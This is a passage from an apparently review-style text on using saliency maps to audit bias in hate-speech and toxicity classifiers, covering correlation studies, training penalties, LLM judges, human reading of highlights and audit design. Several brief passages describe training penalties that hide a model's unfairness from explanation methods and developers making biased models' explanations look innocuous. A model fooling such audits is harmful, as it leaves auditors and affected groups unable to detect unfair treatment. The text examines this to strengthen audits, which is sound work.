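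Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear relationship between comprehensiveness and bias detection. Across all 15 methods they tested on each model, the correlation between the two is 0.19 for BERT and 0.47 for Qwen3-4B. Fifteen methods are too few for a precise estimate, and the Qwen3-4B figure is consistent with a moderate connection.

They give two reasons why the measures can diverge. First, comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the ranking of every token, while the bias score uses only the identity term. Second, the faithfulness measures mask words, whereas individual unfairness is measured by replacing one group with another. A method can predict the effect of masking "women" in "I hate women" and still poorly predict the effect of replacing it with "men".

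### What the correlations leave out

The gradient norm has a correlation of .50 with unfairness, so it accounts for only a quarter of the variation in unfairness (.50² = .25). Occlusion accounts for 38% in BERT, and the gradient norm accounts for 10% in Qwen3-4B. These figures are rough because each correlation in the table is an average over groups and predicted labels.

The average also uses absolute values, so a method with correlations of .5, .5, −.5 and −.5 across two groups and two labels would score .50, even though an auditor wouldn't know whether to worry about high scores or low ones. With 1,000 comments per correlation, a useless method would average about .025 by chance, so SHAP's .02 and integrated gradients' .04 in Qwen3-4B are practically indistinguishable from no relationship.

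Signed scores can also fail to correlate with unfairness even when their absolute values match it exactly. For example, if three comments have occlusion scores of −0.4, 0 and 0.4 and unfairness of 0.4, 0 and 0.4, the correlation is zero. Some of the gap between the mean and the L2 norm may therefore come from the sign rather than the pooling. However, removing the sign made little difference to occlusion, the only method for which Wang and colleagues tried it.

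Confidence could also produce part of the correlation. This is an inference from how probabilities behave, not a finding of the study. Suppose replacing the group's name lowers the logit by 1 in each of two comments. If the logit falls from 0 to −1, the probability drops from 0.50 to 0.27. If it falls from 5 to 4, the probability drops from 0.993 to 0.982. The second drop is about 20 times smaller, so the second prediction looks fairer even though the name had the same effect on the logit.

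Gradients of the probability also shrink as the model becomes more confident. Saliency scores and unfairness would then both rise and fall with the model's uncertainty, even if the identity term always had the same effect on the logit. The scores of ordinary words in the comment would vary with uncertainty too, so they might also correlate with unfairness.

Two of the study's results fit this explanation. First, the researchers tried normalising the scores, but raw scores worked best. Normalising within each comment would remove a factor that all its tokens share. Second, unfairness averaged only 0.09 points in half of Qwen3-4B's predictions, as one would expect if the model's confidence in most of them was close to 100%. Correlating unfairness with the score of a random word, or with confidence alone, would show how much the identity term's own score contributes.

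The measure of individual unfairness can also miss differences between groups, because it compares the original probability with the average over the other groups, and differences in opposite directions cancel. If a comment about Muslims scores 0.50, and the same comment scores 0.20 when changed to be about Christians and 0.80 when changed to be about Jews, the average of the other two is 0.50 and the individual unfairness is zero. This can't happen with race or gender in the study, because each had only two groups.

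### Choosing the fairer model

Wang and colleagues also tested whether saliency can replace a fairness test when a developer is choosing between models. They compared seven versions of each BERT-like model, six of them trained with a method meant to reduce bias, and four prompts for each large language model. They ranked the versions by the average absolute saliency score on identity terms in a validation set of 200 or 500 comments, then checked the ranking against individual unfairness on the test set.

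No explanation method consistently matched directly measuring individual unfairness on the validation set, either at ranking the models or at picking the fairest one. For the large language models, the direct measurement ranked all four prompts correctly, so saliency could not improve the ranking. Neither approach could predict which model would have the smallest differences in error rates between groups.

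Saliency scores are easier to compare between predictions from one model than between models, because their scale can change from one model to the next. In BERT, doubling the length of every summed embedding would leave the predictions unchanged, since LayerNorm rescales them, but it would halve the gradient norms, so the model would look half as dependent on identity terms. Debiasing methods that retrain the network could change the scale in less obvious ways. A change in scale between models can't explain the failure with Qwen3, where only the prompt differed.

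Individual unfairness isn't enough to choose a model by, either. Adding copies of the training comments with the groups swapped reduced BERT's individual unfairness for race from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the measure of how much false-positive rates differed between groups rose from 0.50 to 5.88, and the one for false negatives rose from 10.04 to 18.45. Swapping "black" and "white" can thus have almost no effect on a classifier's predictions even though its errors on real comments about black and white people have become more uneven.

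### Penalising the scores in training

Like Kennedy and colleagues, Wang and colleagues penalized the scores of identity terms during training, but they tried many more explanation methods and chose the penalty's strength by a combination of accuracy and fairness. Their most practical finding is that most of the penalties reduced several kinds of unfairness with little loss of accuracy. The difference between groups' false-negative rates improved most consistently, meaning that the classifiers missed toxic comments about the groups more evenly. Penalties on attention weights and on the L2 version of gradient × input had the best overall balance.

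The benefits were less uniform for integrated gradients, which they tried only on BERT and race. The L1 version of the penalty cut the disparity in false negatives from 8.85 to 2.14 and individual unfairness from 3.64 to 2.98, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. But the disparity in false positives rose from 1.04 to 3.34, even in the models selected for doing well on that measure. A platform mainly concerned with not hiding harmless comments about a minority would have little reason to use this penalty.

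Combining the two approaches lowered individual unfairness further. For race, it was 1.47 with a penalty on gradient × input, 0.55 with the exchanged copies, and 0.001 with both. Such a low value should be reported with accuracy, because a classifier that ignored identity terms or gave every comment the same score would have an individual unfairness of zero.

Wang and colleagues took the formula for this penalty from a 2020 study by Dimanov and colleagues, who used it to hide models' unfairness from several explanation methods. The penalty can reduce a model's dependence on identity terms, but it can also lower their saliency scores without reducing that dependence. Dimanov and colleagues set the penalty's strength by accuracy alone, which may explain why it hid unfairness in their models but made Wang and colleagues' models fairer.

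To test whether the penalty had made the detectors less reliable, Wang and colleagues repeated the correlation test on BERT models trained to have low scores for race. Occlusion, the gradient norm and the L2 version of gradient × input remained reliable, and some correlations rose. Attention weights became much less informative, especially when the penalty had targeted attention. Integrated gradients also deteriorated after training with a gradient-based penalty.

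It is therefore safest to audit with substitutions, or with a different kind of method from the one used in training. The developers in this experiment were trying to make their models fairer, so the results provide little evidence about models that someone has deliberately trained to deceive an auditor.

### Comparison with language models as judges

Another way to look for biased predictions is to ask a language model. Wang and colleagues did this for Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments about race, using Qwen3-4B itself and the larger GPT-OSS-120B as judges. The judges either stated whether bias had influenced the prediction or listed the five words that mattered most to it. In the second case, a prediction counted as biased if the list contained an identity term.

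| Detector | Predictions flagged | Unfairness if flagged | Unfairness if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient norm, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged only about 2% of its own predictions, and the flagged predictions were much fairer than the rest. Asking it for the most important words worked better, but the gradient norm separated fair from unfair predictions far more sharply. GPT-OSS-120B's direct answers were the most selective of the judges' results, but the predictions it left unflagged still had an average unfairness of 2.35 points.

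The gradient had an advantage in this comparison because it is computed from the internals of the model that made the prediction, and GPT-OSS-120B had no access to those. Both judges are also much weaker than today's strongest models. The results are a good reason not to rely on a small model's account of its own bias, but they don't show how well a current frontier model would judge.

### What saliency adds to substitution

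Wang and colleagues graded every saliency method by how well it predicted the result of a substitution test. An auditor can run that test directly instead of estimating its result with saliency, which often takes more computation. For race, the test needs one additional run of the classifier per comment and no gradients. The gradient norm needs a forward and a backward pass, which took 0.24 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B. Integrated gradients took 1.8 seconds and occlusion 4.2.

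Saliency also has only a limited advantage in training. Gradient scores can serve as a penalty because they have useful derivatives, but so does the difference between a model's outputs for the original comment and for a copy that names a different group. Adding such copies to the training data requires no special penalty.

Saliency may be more useful when a substitution doesn't make sense. Replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" in a comment about Ramadan produces an odd sentence, and the classifier's output might change because of the oddity. A saliency map can score the original comment instead. However, the correlations between saliency and unfairness come from comments where researchers made substitutions, so an auditor has to assume that the scores mean the same thing where substitution fails.

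When restricted to a list of identity terms, neither method can detect bias that depends on other words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Such a tweet may not name any group. A saliency map of the whole tweet might highlight spellings or grammatical forms typical of the dialect, which could suggest a substitution the auditor hadn't considered. Wang and colleagues' experiments don't test this use, because they ignored the scores of all other words.

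### Maps that work better for some groups

An auditor who compares average scores across groups also has to assume that the maps are equally good for each group. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested this for gender by comparing the faithfulness, robustness and complexity of explanations. It found significant gender differences in explanation quality in several language models, even when the models' predictions showed no significant bias. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result outside language processing, where the accuracy of LIME's explanations differed between protected groups in data from finance, healthcare, admissions and criminal justice.

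If a method is less faithful for comments about women, a lower average score for "women" than for "men" could be due to the method. Unequal tokenisation or the difference in confidence described above could also cause this gap.

Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, measured whether saliency maps for HateXplain posts agree with human annotators equally well across groups. They scored the maps from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the words annotators had highlighted ranked nearer the top. With integrated gradients for BERT, the average was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees. They report the largest gap between groups as 0.08, although these two averages differ by 0.11.

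The researchers then trained RoBERTa both to predict the annotators' highlights and to hide the targeted group from a second classifier that tried to identify it. This reduced the reported gap from 0.06 for ordinary RoBERTa to 0.03. In a separate comparison of the components, hiding the group accounted for most of the reduction, while training on the highlights mainly improved average agreement.

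These gaps concern plausibility, so they don't show that the maps were less faithful for refugees, and they may not reflect any difference in the maps. A random ranking scores higher on this measure when annotators highlight a larger share of the words, so longer highlights in posts about women would be enough to produce a gap. Talukdar and colleagues also warn that estimates for small groups such as refugees are less reliable. A gap in plausibility could still matter to moderators who see the maps, because the explanations would look less convincing for some groups than for others.

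### When a classifier reacts too little

Most work on identity terms looks for classifiers that react to them too strongly. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found the opposite fault in current language models. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detection, and filled each with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four models classified the sentences and gave a short rationale for each decision.

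All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups. The miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points higher with Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points higher with DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 labelled "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as hate speech targeting a protected characteristic. It labelled the same sentence about women as not hateful and described the disdain as "strong personal dislike". Hy4 missed the version about women in 30 templates. In 22 of them, its rationale for that version described the statement as personal or as not targeting a group, while its rationale for at least one other group cited protected status.

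Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't close the gap. Hy4's excess for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition doesn't mention immigrants and the model treated them as not covered.

GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about black people, far more than for any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical templates, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false positives involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes for some groups but not for others. Without comparing identical templates, an auditor could easily have mistaken this difference in the test material for a difference in how the model treats the groups.

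The rationales are text that the models generated, so they may not describe how the models reached their decisions. Wang and Song treat them as the models' stated criteria, which an auditor can compare between groups without assuming they are faithful. The error rates don't depend on the rationales.

These missed cases are a problem for any audit that ranks comments by the saliency of their identity terms. If a classifier treats "women" as irrelevant in a hateful sentence, a faithful map should give the word a low score, and the comment would rank near the bottom. A training penalty on identity terms could make the fault worse, since it rewards the model for ignoring the word that makes the sentence hate speech. Replacing "women" with "trans people" reveals the difference in how the classifier treats the two groups.

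## How people read highlighted text

An accurate saliency score is of little use to an audit if the reader misjudges it. Readers sometimes misread the score that a colour represents, and even when they read it correctly, they can draw the wrong conclusion about the classifier.

### Colour and perceived importance

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in red. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model supposedly judging the sentiment. The researchers had chosen the shades at random, so any effect of a word's length or meaning on the ratings came from how people read the shading.

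A word's shade had by far the largest effect on how important readers rated it. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Words in short sentences got higher ratings than words in long ones, and a word with the same shade seemed less important when other words in the sentence were darker. Ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences, so an auditor might judge the same highlight differently at the start and end of a long session.

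Participants saw strongly positive or negative words as more important than slightly positive words highlighted in the same shade. Schuff and colleagues think people partly answered an easier question, which was how important they themselves would have found each word. One participant rated a red-shaded full stop only 3 because they saw no reason it would matter. But punctuation did affect some predictions in the tweet classifier that Pezeshkpour and colleagues examined, so a reader like this would have discounted a correct highlight there.

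Not all of these effects recurred in the paper's other two studies. In one, word length, sentence length and presentation order also influenced 25 German speakers who read maps for a supposed fact-checking model. In the other, 60 new participants saw real integrated gradients scores. Word length and the word's rank within the sentence still had an effect, but sentiment had no significant effect. The evidence that emotional words look more important than their shading indicates is therefore weaker than the evidence for an effect of word length.

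The 60 participants also saw two alternative displays. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, since a long word no longer got a larger patch of colour. In the other display, the researchers adjusted the shades to cancel the expected misperceptions. This removed the drift over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither display corrected most of the other effects.

The highlighting of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) had 100 people rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. A high score on one word could make its neighbour seem more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York", and less important if they were unrelated. The direction of these effects varied between random shades and real SHAP scores,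 and they were much weaker than the effect of the word's own shade. The same effects could occur with "black people" or "gay men" in a saliency map of a hateful comment, although the study didn't include such texts.

### Highlights that make sense

Saliency maps of hate-speech classifiers are especially likely to look right. In *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) trained BERT to recognise gender stereotypes. They compared the words that four explanation methods ranked as influential with the words that at least two of three annotators had highlighted, and the overlap scores were between 32% and 38%. The methods matched people's choices better on hate speech, which Jeyaraj and Delany attribute to its strong word markers. The closer match made the maps more plausible, but it doesn't necessarily mean they were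 more faithful to the classifier.

SHAP, integrated gradients and attention weights overlapped by 93% to 96%, but this is not strong evidence that they confirm one another. All three selected more words per text than LIME or the annotators did, and methods that each select most of a short text will overlap heavily whatever their scores are. Jeyaraj and Delany also report that the methods rarely picked out pronouns such as "he" and "she". They had excluded stopwords, the common words that text-processing software often filters out, and standard stopword lists contain these pronouns. An auditor who removes stopwords from a saliency map could delete the identity terms they are looking for.

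A reader who sees a convincing highlight may stop looking too early. Suppose a classifier flags "Muslims are idiots" and the map shades "idiots" darkest. Most readers would consider the insult a good reason and move on. But the classifier may flag nearly anything that mentions Muslims, as one of the models that Balkır and colleagues tested did. The map may still be right to highlight the insult, because the insult and the group's name could each be enough to get the comment flagged. In that case, deleting "idiots" would reveal the bias, because the comment would stay flagged.

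When the prediction is wrong, the same kind of highlight looks like a mistake. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments and examined SHAP and integrated gradients maps of individual predictions. The classifier was right about 94% of 4,000 test comments, but 92% of the test comments were harmless, and 118 of the 314 comments it flagged were false alarms. In correctly flagged comments, SHAP gave high scores to explicit insults and emotional words. In false alarms, it sometimes gave high scores to a single swear word or political term that wasn't abusive in context. One false alarm was a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses".

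Dhara and Sheth call this lexical over-attribution and conclude that the classifier relies too much on trigger words. If they are right, the classifier probably also relies on trigger words in the comments it flags correctly, where the highlights look sensible. An auditor who read only those comments would miss the fault.

However, the case studies don't establish that the classifier had this fault. Dhara and Sheth judged the maps by reading representative examples, and didn't remove the trigger words to check whether the predictions changed. Integrated gradients spread the credit over many more words for the same classifier's predictions, so some of the concentration on single words may come from SHAP. The more diffuse maps were also harder to interpret. For a comment that the classifier gave a 99.7% probability of being harmless, the highest-scoring tokens included "away", "war", "to" and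 "http", from which a moderator would learn very little. No moderators took part in the study, so we can't tell from it whether either kind of map would help them.

### Judging bias from a map

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested how people respond to highlights that look suspicious or innocent. Participants read short biographies and, with a recommendation from an AI system, decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The system used and highlighted gendered words for one group and words relevant to the occupation for the other.

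People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the recommendation when gendered words were highlighted, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business. They suspected gender bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than those of people who saw occupational words highlighted. Schoeffer and colleagues report that participants who saw the occupational highlights made more decisions that fitted gender stereotypes, such as classifying male teachers as professors. The gap in error rates between men and women grew with occupational highlights and shrank with gendered ones.

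Participants responded to highlighted gendered words by correcting for bias in general, but they did not get better at telling which recommendations were wrong. This can narrow a gap between groups while leaving just as many people misclassified. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that such explanations do not reliably make decisions fairer.

Wang and colleagues ran a small study of whether people can spot racial bias in toxicity predictions from a map. They sampled 48 correctly classified comments from Civil Comments that mention black or white people, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. Six annotators first judged each comment's toxicity themselves, then saw three maps of the model's prediction, either all signed or all unsigned. They rated from 1 to 5 how easy each map was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on race-related bias or stereotypes. The researchers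 correlated the bias ratings with individual unfairness.

| Map | Correlation of bias ratings with unfairness | Ease of interpretation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | .433 | 2.920 |
| Attention weights | .402 | 2.256 |
| Occlusion | .342 | 2.780 |
| SHAP | .254 | 2.518 |
| Gradient × input, L2 | .123 | 3.179 |
| Gradient × input, mean | −.078 | 2.439 |

Annotators found maps from the L2 version of gradient × input the easiest to interpret, but these maps were among the least useful for spotting bias. Attention maps ranked second for usefulness even though they were the hardest to interpret. The L2 version had done well as an automatic detector on both models, so its scores probably contained information that the annotators missed.

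The two occlusion maps show the same numbers, but one also shows whether each word raised or lowered the predicted class's probability. Annotators did slightly better without this information, and four of the six said unsigned maps helped them more. Individual unfairness does not depend on the direction of a change, so the sign may have distracted them in this task. A moderator who wants to know whether a word counted for or against a comment would still need the sign.

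With only 48 comments, the ranking could easily change in a repeat of the study. The 95% confidence interval is roughly .17 to .64 for the best correlation, .433, and about −.17 to .39 for the correlation of .123. The annotators also never rated bias without a map. Some may have guessed from the wording which comments a model was likely to treat unfairly, and that part of the correlation would not come from the highlights. Every prediction in the sample was correct, whereas auditors are often most concerned with harmless comments that a classifier has wrongly flagged.

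### Deciding with and without highlights

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) reports an experiment that compared people who saw highlighted text with people who didn't. The researchers asked 480 crowdworkers to estimate what percentage of people would consider a Wikipedia comment toxic, choosing from four bands between 0% and 100%. The correct answer for each comment came from the ratings of 54 other people. Some participants saw a model's prediction, some saw red highlights on the words the model classified as toxic, and some saw both. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the model had misclassified, so its accuracy on the sample was only 37.5%.

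| Help given | Correct | Toxicity underestimated | Toxicity overestimated | Agreement with model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 9.9 |

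Highlights didn't significantly change people's accuracy or how often they agreed with a visible prediction, which Carton and colleagues used as a measure of trust. Seeing the prediction made people follow the model whether it was right or wrong. Adding highlights didn't help them tell the difference and only removed the extra time they had needed to weigh the prediction.

Participants who saw highlights without a prediction underestimated toxicity more often and overestimated it less often than those who had no help. The model highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, and participants seem to have taken the lack of highlights as a sign that a comment wasn't toxic. They were more willing to question a highlight than the absence of one. Such maps could therefore lead a platform that already misses a lot of abuse to miss more.

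Unfaithful maps are an unlikely explanation for the result, because one part of the model selected the words to highlight and another made the prediction from those words alone. The keyword highlights came from a separate linear classifier that ignored context, so they may not have matched the words the model used, yet they led to almost the same results. Participants apparently used both kinds of highlight to find offensive words quickly, and a simple word list works about as well for that. The comparison is not very sensitive, though, because the model classified about half of the comments as harmless, and those had few highlights of either kind.

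*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on AI-advised decisions, reports that explanations may raise people's confidence and make the AI seem more useful without necessarily improving their decisions. Where decisions did improve, it was often unclear whether people had understood the advice better or merely followed it more.

The best results for highlights come from professional moderators. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves et al., 2024), 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts, a third of them with coloured tags on the relevant words. In "immigrants are parasites", for instance, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, without a significant change in accuracy, while a general description of the violated rule saved no time. Most moderators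 (84%) preferred the tags. Nine of the 25 became significantly faster. Three became slower, and all three had started the experiment with the tagged posts.

These tags were much better than a saliency map because human annotators wrote them and labeled the role the words play in the violation, which highlighting can't show. Calabrese and colleagues avoided machine-generated tags because the best available model scored only 53% on a combined measure of precision and completeness. They included wrong explanations for 10% of the posts, but these didn't significantly reduce accuracy, possibly because experienced moderators know the rules well enough to ignore them.

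Some hateful posts contain no word worth highlighting because the prejudice is only implied. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers a sentence explaining the implied stereotype. Across 454 participants, expert-written explanations raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points, and explanations from GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, raised it by 2.4. Naming only the targeted group, which is roughly what a highlight on an identity term does, slowed people by about four seconds per post without making them more accurate. When GPT-3.5 wrongly described one subtly toxic post as harmless, only 39.8% of participants judged it correctly, compared with 55.4% of those given no explanation.

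## What a saliency map can establish in an audit

An auditor who reads the colours correctly still has to decide what they are evidence of. A saliency map can lead the auditor to blame a system for a fault it doesn't have (a false accusation) or to miss a fault it does have (a false clearance). For each of five claims an audit might make, the table lists the error a saliency map is most likely to cause and the test that would settle the claim.

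| Claim | What a map contributes | Likely error | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| This decision depended on an identity term | A word to test | Either | Substitution in that comment |
| The system generally relies on identity terms | An order in which to test decisions | False accusation | Substitution in a random sample, and error rates by group |
| The system doesn't rely on them | Very little | False clearance | The same tests, plus a functional test set such as HateCheck |
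| System A is fairer than system B | Almost nothing | Either | One fairness measure, applied to both systems on the same comments |
| Someone is misusing the system, for instance to suppress political speech | Words that hint at another purpose | Either | Matched texts sent through the whole system, and its internal records |

### A single decision

In an invented example, a platform removes comments with a toxicity probability above 0.5, and its classifier gives "Muslims always park across my drive" a probability of 0.62. The saliency map highlights "Muslims". The auditor substitutes other groups and gets 0.31 for "Christians" and 0.58 for "Jews". The platform would keep the comment about Christians but remove the one about Jews, a difference the map could not have shown.

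Sarpong and Commey list claims that applied papers make but attribution scores don't support without strong extra assumptions. One is that a feature caused the prediction. Another is that increasing the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. An auditor of a text classifier can avoid these assumptions by changing a word and running the model again.

Substituting one group's name for another can also reveal no bias in a single decision even when the classifier is biased. If the insult in "Muslims are idiots" is enough to get the comment flagged, the comment stays flagged whichever group it names, even if the same classifier flags harmless comments about Muslims. The auditor has to look at other comments to find that bias.

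### The whole system

Suppose an audit covers 10,000 decisions, 5% of which would change if another group's term replaced the original one. A saliency map flags 80% of those decisions and 15% of the rest.

| | Depends on the term | Doesn't depend on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,425 | 1,825 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,075 | 8,175 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The map flags most of the biased decisions, but only 22% of the decisions it flags are biased. An auditor who reported all 1,825 flagged decisions as biased would be wrong about 1,425 of them.

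The proportion of flagged decisions is also a poor estimate of how often the system relies on identity terms. Here the map flags 18.25% of decisions, and it would flag 15% if none of them depended on such a term. An auditor who knew both of the map's rates could correct for this:

$$\frac{0.1825-0.15}{0.80-0.15}=0.05$$

But a small error in the assumed rates can distort the correction. If the map flagged 18% of unaffected decisions and the auditor assumed 15%, a system with no dependence at all would seem to rely on identity terms in 4.6% of decisions. The auditor can learn the map's rates only from substitution tests, which could measure that dependence directly. In a random sample of 600 decisions, about 30 would change under substitution, giving an estimate of 5% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.3% to 6.7%.

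A second attribution method helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates but its errors were independent, both methods would flag 320 of the dependent decisions and about 214 of the others, so 60% of their shared flags would be right. If the two methods always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 22%. In BERT, gradient × input and zero-baseline integrated gradients make nearly the same mistakes.

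Even a precise estimate of how much the system relies on words that name groups doesn't show that it treats those groups unfairly, because hate speech has a target and the system may need those words to identify it. To test for unfair treatment, the auditor has to use labelled comments to count how often the system removes harmless comments about each group and how often it leaves hateful ones up.

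It is harder to show that a system doesn't rely on identity terms. If an auditor runs substitutions on 300 randomly chosen decisions and none of them changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper confidence limit), or 100 decisions in 10,000. A saliency map that flags no identity terms is even weaker evidence. In the example, an auditor who assumed that the unflagged decisions didn't depend on identity terms would miss 100 that did.

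Functional test sets such as HateCheck cover some of what a random sample misses. Their sentences test one ability at a time, such as telling hate speech from a comment that quotes it to condemn it. They can also reveal a system that reacts too weakly to a group's name, as Wang and Song found for hateful statements about women. Sarpong and Commey report that a developer can make a biased model's explanations look innocuous, so an auditor can't clear a system on explanations alone.

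### Which of two systems is fairer

The map's error rates can differ between systems, which can make the system that relies more on identity terms look better. Suppose system A is the one above, where 5% of decisions depend on identity terms and the map flags 18.25% of all decisions. In system B, 8% of decisions depend on identity terms. The map again flags 80% of these, but it flags only 10% of the rest, compared with 15% for A. It flags 15.6% of B's decisions in total, so B looks better than A although it relies on identity terms more often. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, real saliency scores also failed to rank models reliably.

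The auditor also has to choose what "fairer" means. The table compares two BERT classifiers on comments about black and white people, one trained normally and one trained with causal debiasing. The first three rows give the gap between the two groups in percentage points, and the last gives average individual unfairness.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Causal debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 2.05 | 0.00 |
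| Gap in false positives | 0.50 | 3.90 |
| Gap in false negatives | 10.04 | 7.98 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.17 | 3.83 |

Causal debiasing closed the gap in accuracy, but the gap in false positives grew almost eightfold. A platform worried about hiding harmless comments would probably prefer the ordinary model, while one worried about missing abuse might prefer the debiased model. An auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results, because that choice could determine which model looks better.

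### Suspected misuse

An auditor might suspect that a platform uses its toxicity classifier to suppress criticism of the government. Saliency maps that often highlight the names of ministers, parties or protests are a reason to investigate. But a classifier trained only to detect toxicity could produce the same maps, because people often insult politicians and the classifier can learn to treat a frequently insulted politician's name as a sign of toxicity.

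An audit could just as well wrongly clear a system, because the map covers only the classifier. A blocklist, a lower cut-off for certain topics or an instruction to human moderators could suppress the same comments without changing the map.

The auditor can instead send matched comments through the whole system. For example, each of 200 pairs might make the same complaint, once about the governing party and once about the opposition. Suppose the system removes only the criticism of the governing party in 30 pairs and only the criticism of the opposition in 10. If these two outcomes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 2 of every 1,000 audits. The result would show unequal treatment, but biased training data could cause it as easily as a political order. To establish intent, the auditor needs records of who changed the cut-off, the blocklist or the moderators'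 instructions, and why.

The auditor also needs a stated purpose to compare the system's behaviour with. In the EU, Article 14 of the Digital Services Act (DSA; Council of the European Union, 2022) provides one by requiring online services to describe their moderation policies and tools, including algorithmic decision-making, in their terms and conditions. Services must also apply their restrictions objectively and proportionately, with regard to freedom of expression. If a platform's terms ban insults and the system removes polite criticism of one party, the auditor can point to a breach without proving a motive.

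### Choosing what to test

Saliency maps are more useful for finding words to test than for replacing the test. Unlike a substitution test, a map doesn't create odd sentences, such as one about Christians observing Ramadan, or need a list of terms in advance. Ebert and colleagues used maps to find the automatically generated "redirect talk:" comments, and few auditors would have thought to list that phrase. An auditor who finds a suspicious word in the maps should test it on new comments, because among thousands of words some will score highly in any one sample by chance.

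The best argument for saliency is that it can help auditors choose which decisions to test with slower methods. Software can swap a group's name quickly, but a person may have to rewrite the rest of the sentence so that it still reads naturally. At one minute per comment, testing all 10,000 decisions in the example would take 167 hours. Testing only the 1,825 flagged ones would take 30 hours and find 400 of the 500 dependent decisions, compared with about 91 in a random sample of the same size.

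The auditor should also test a random sample of the unflagged decisions. In a sample of 300, three or four would probably depend on an identity term. Multiplying the sample's rate by the 8,175 unflagged decisions gives a rough estimate of how many the map missed, and adding the number found among the flagged decisions gives an estimate for the whole system. Unlike the correction above, this doesn't require the auditor to know the map's error rates.

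### What an audit report should record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution. It covers the model, the exact output explained, the unit scored, the baseline, the treatment of missing features, and the path or sampling scheme. It also covers the method's mathematical properties, approximation error, sanity checks, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and known weaknesses. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

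An audit also needs to record how the map relates to actual decisions. The table gives invented entries for an audit of a BERT classifier.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Toxicity classifier, release 4.2, cut-off 0.5, blocklist active |
| Output | Logit for "toxic" minus logit for "non-toxic" |
| Layer | Token vectors after the first LayerNorm |
| Pooling across dimensions | L2 norm of the gradient |
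| Pooling across the pieces of a word | Square root of the sum of squares |
| Baseline | None for the gradient norm; [MASK] for the second method |
| Tokeniser | The model's own; identity terms have one to four pieces |
| Display | Scores divided by the highest score in each comment |
| Second method | Occlusion of whole words |
| Sample | 10,000 random decisions, plus 500 about each small group |
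| Substitution check | All flagged decisions and 300 others, with the replacement terms and the number of changed decisions |

Leaving out any of these can make a result impossible to interpret. If an auditor reported only "gradient × input on BERT", a reader couldn't tell whether the auditor took the gradient before the first LayerNorm, where each token's full score is close to zero regardless of how much the token affects the prediction.

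When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output and score the same units. The next steps are to compare the methods' baselines and treatment of missing features, and to measure each method's approximation error by running it with more steps or samples. A report should call the disagreement substantive only if all of these match. An auditor may still want to report other disagreements, since a platform could otherwise choose the settings that produce the most reassuring map.

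### A published audit based on attribution

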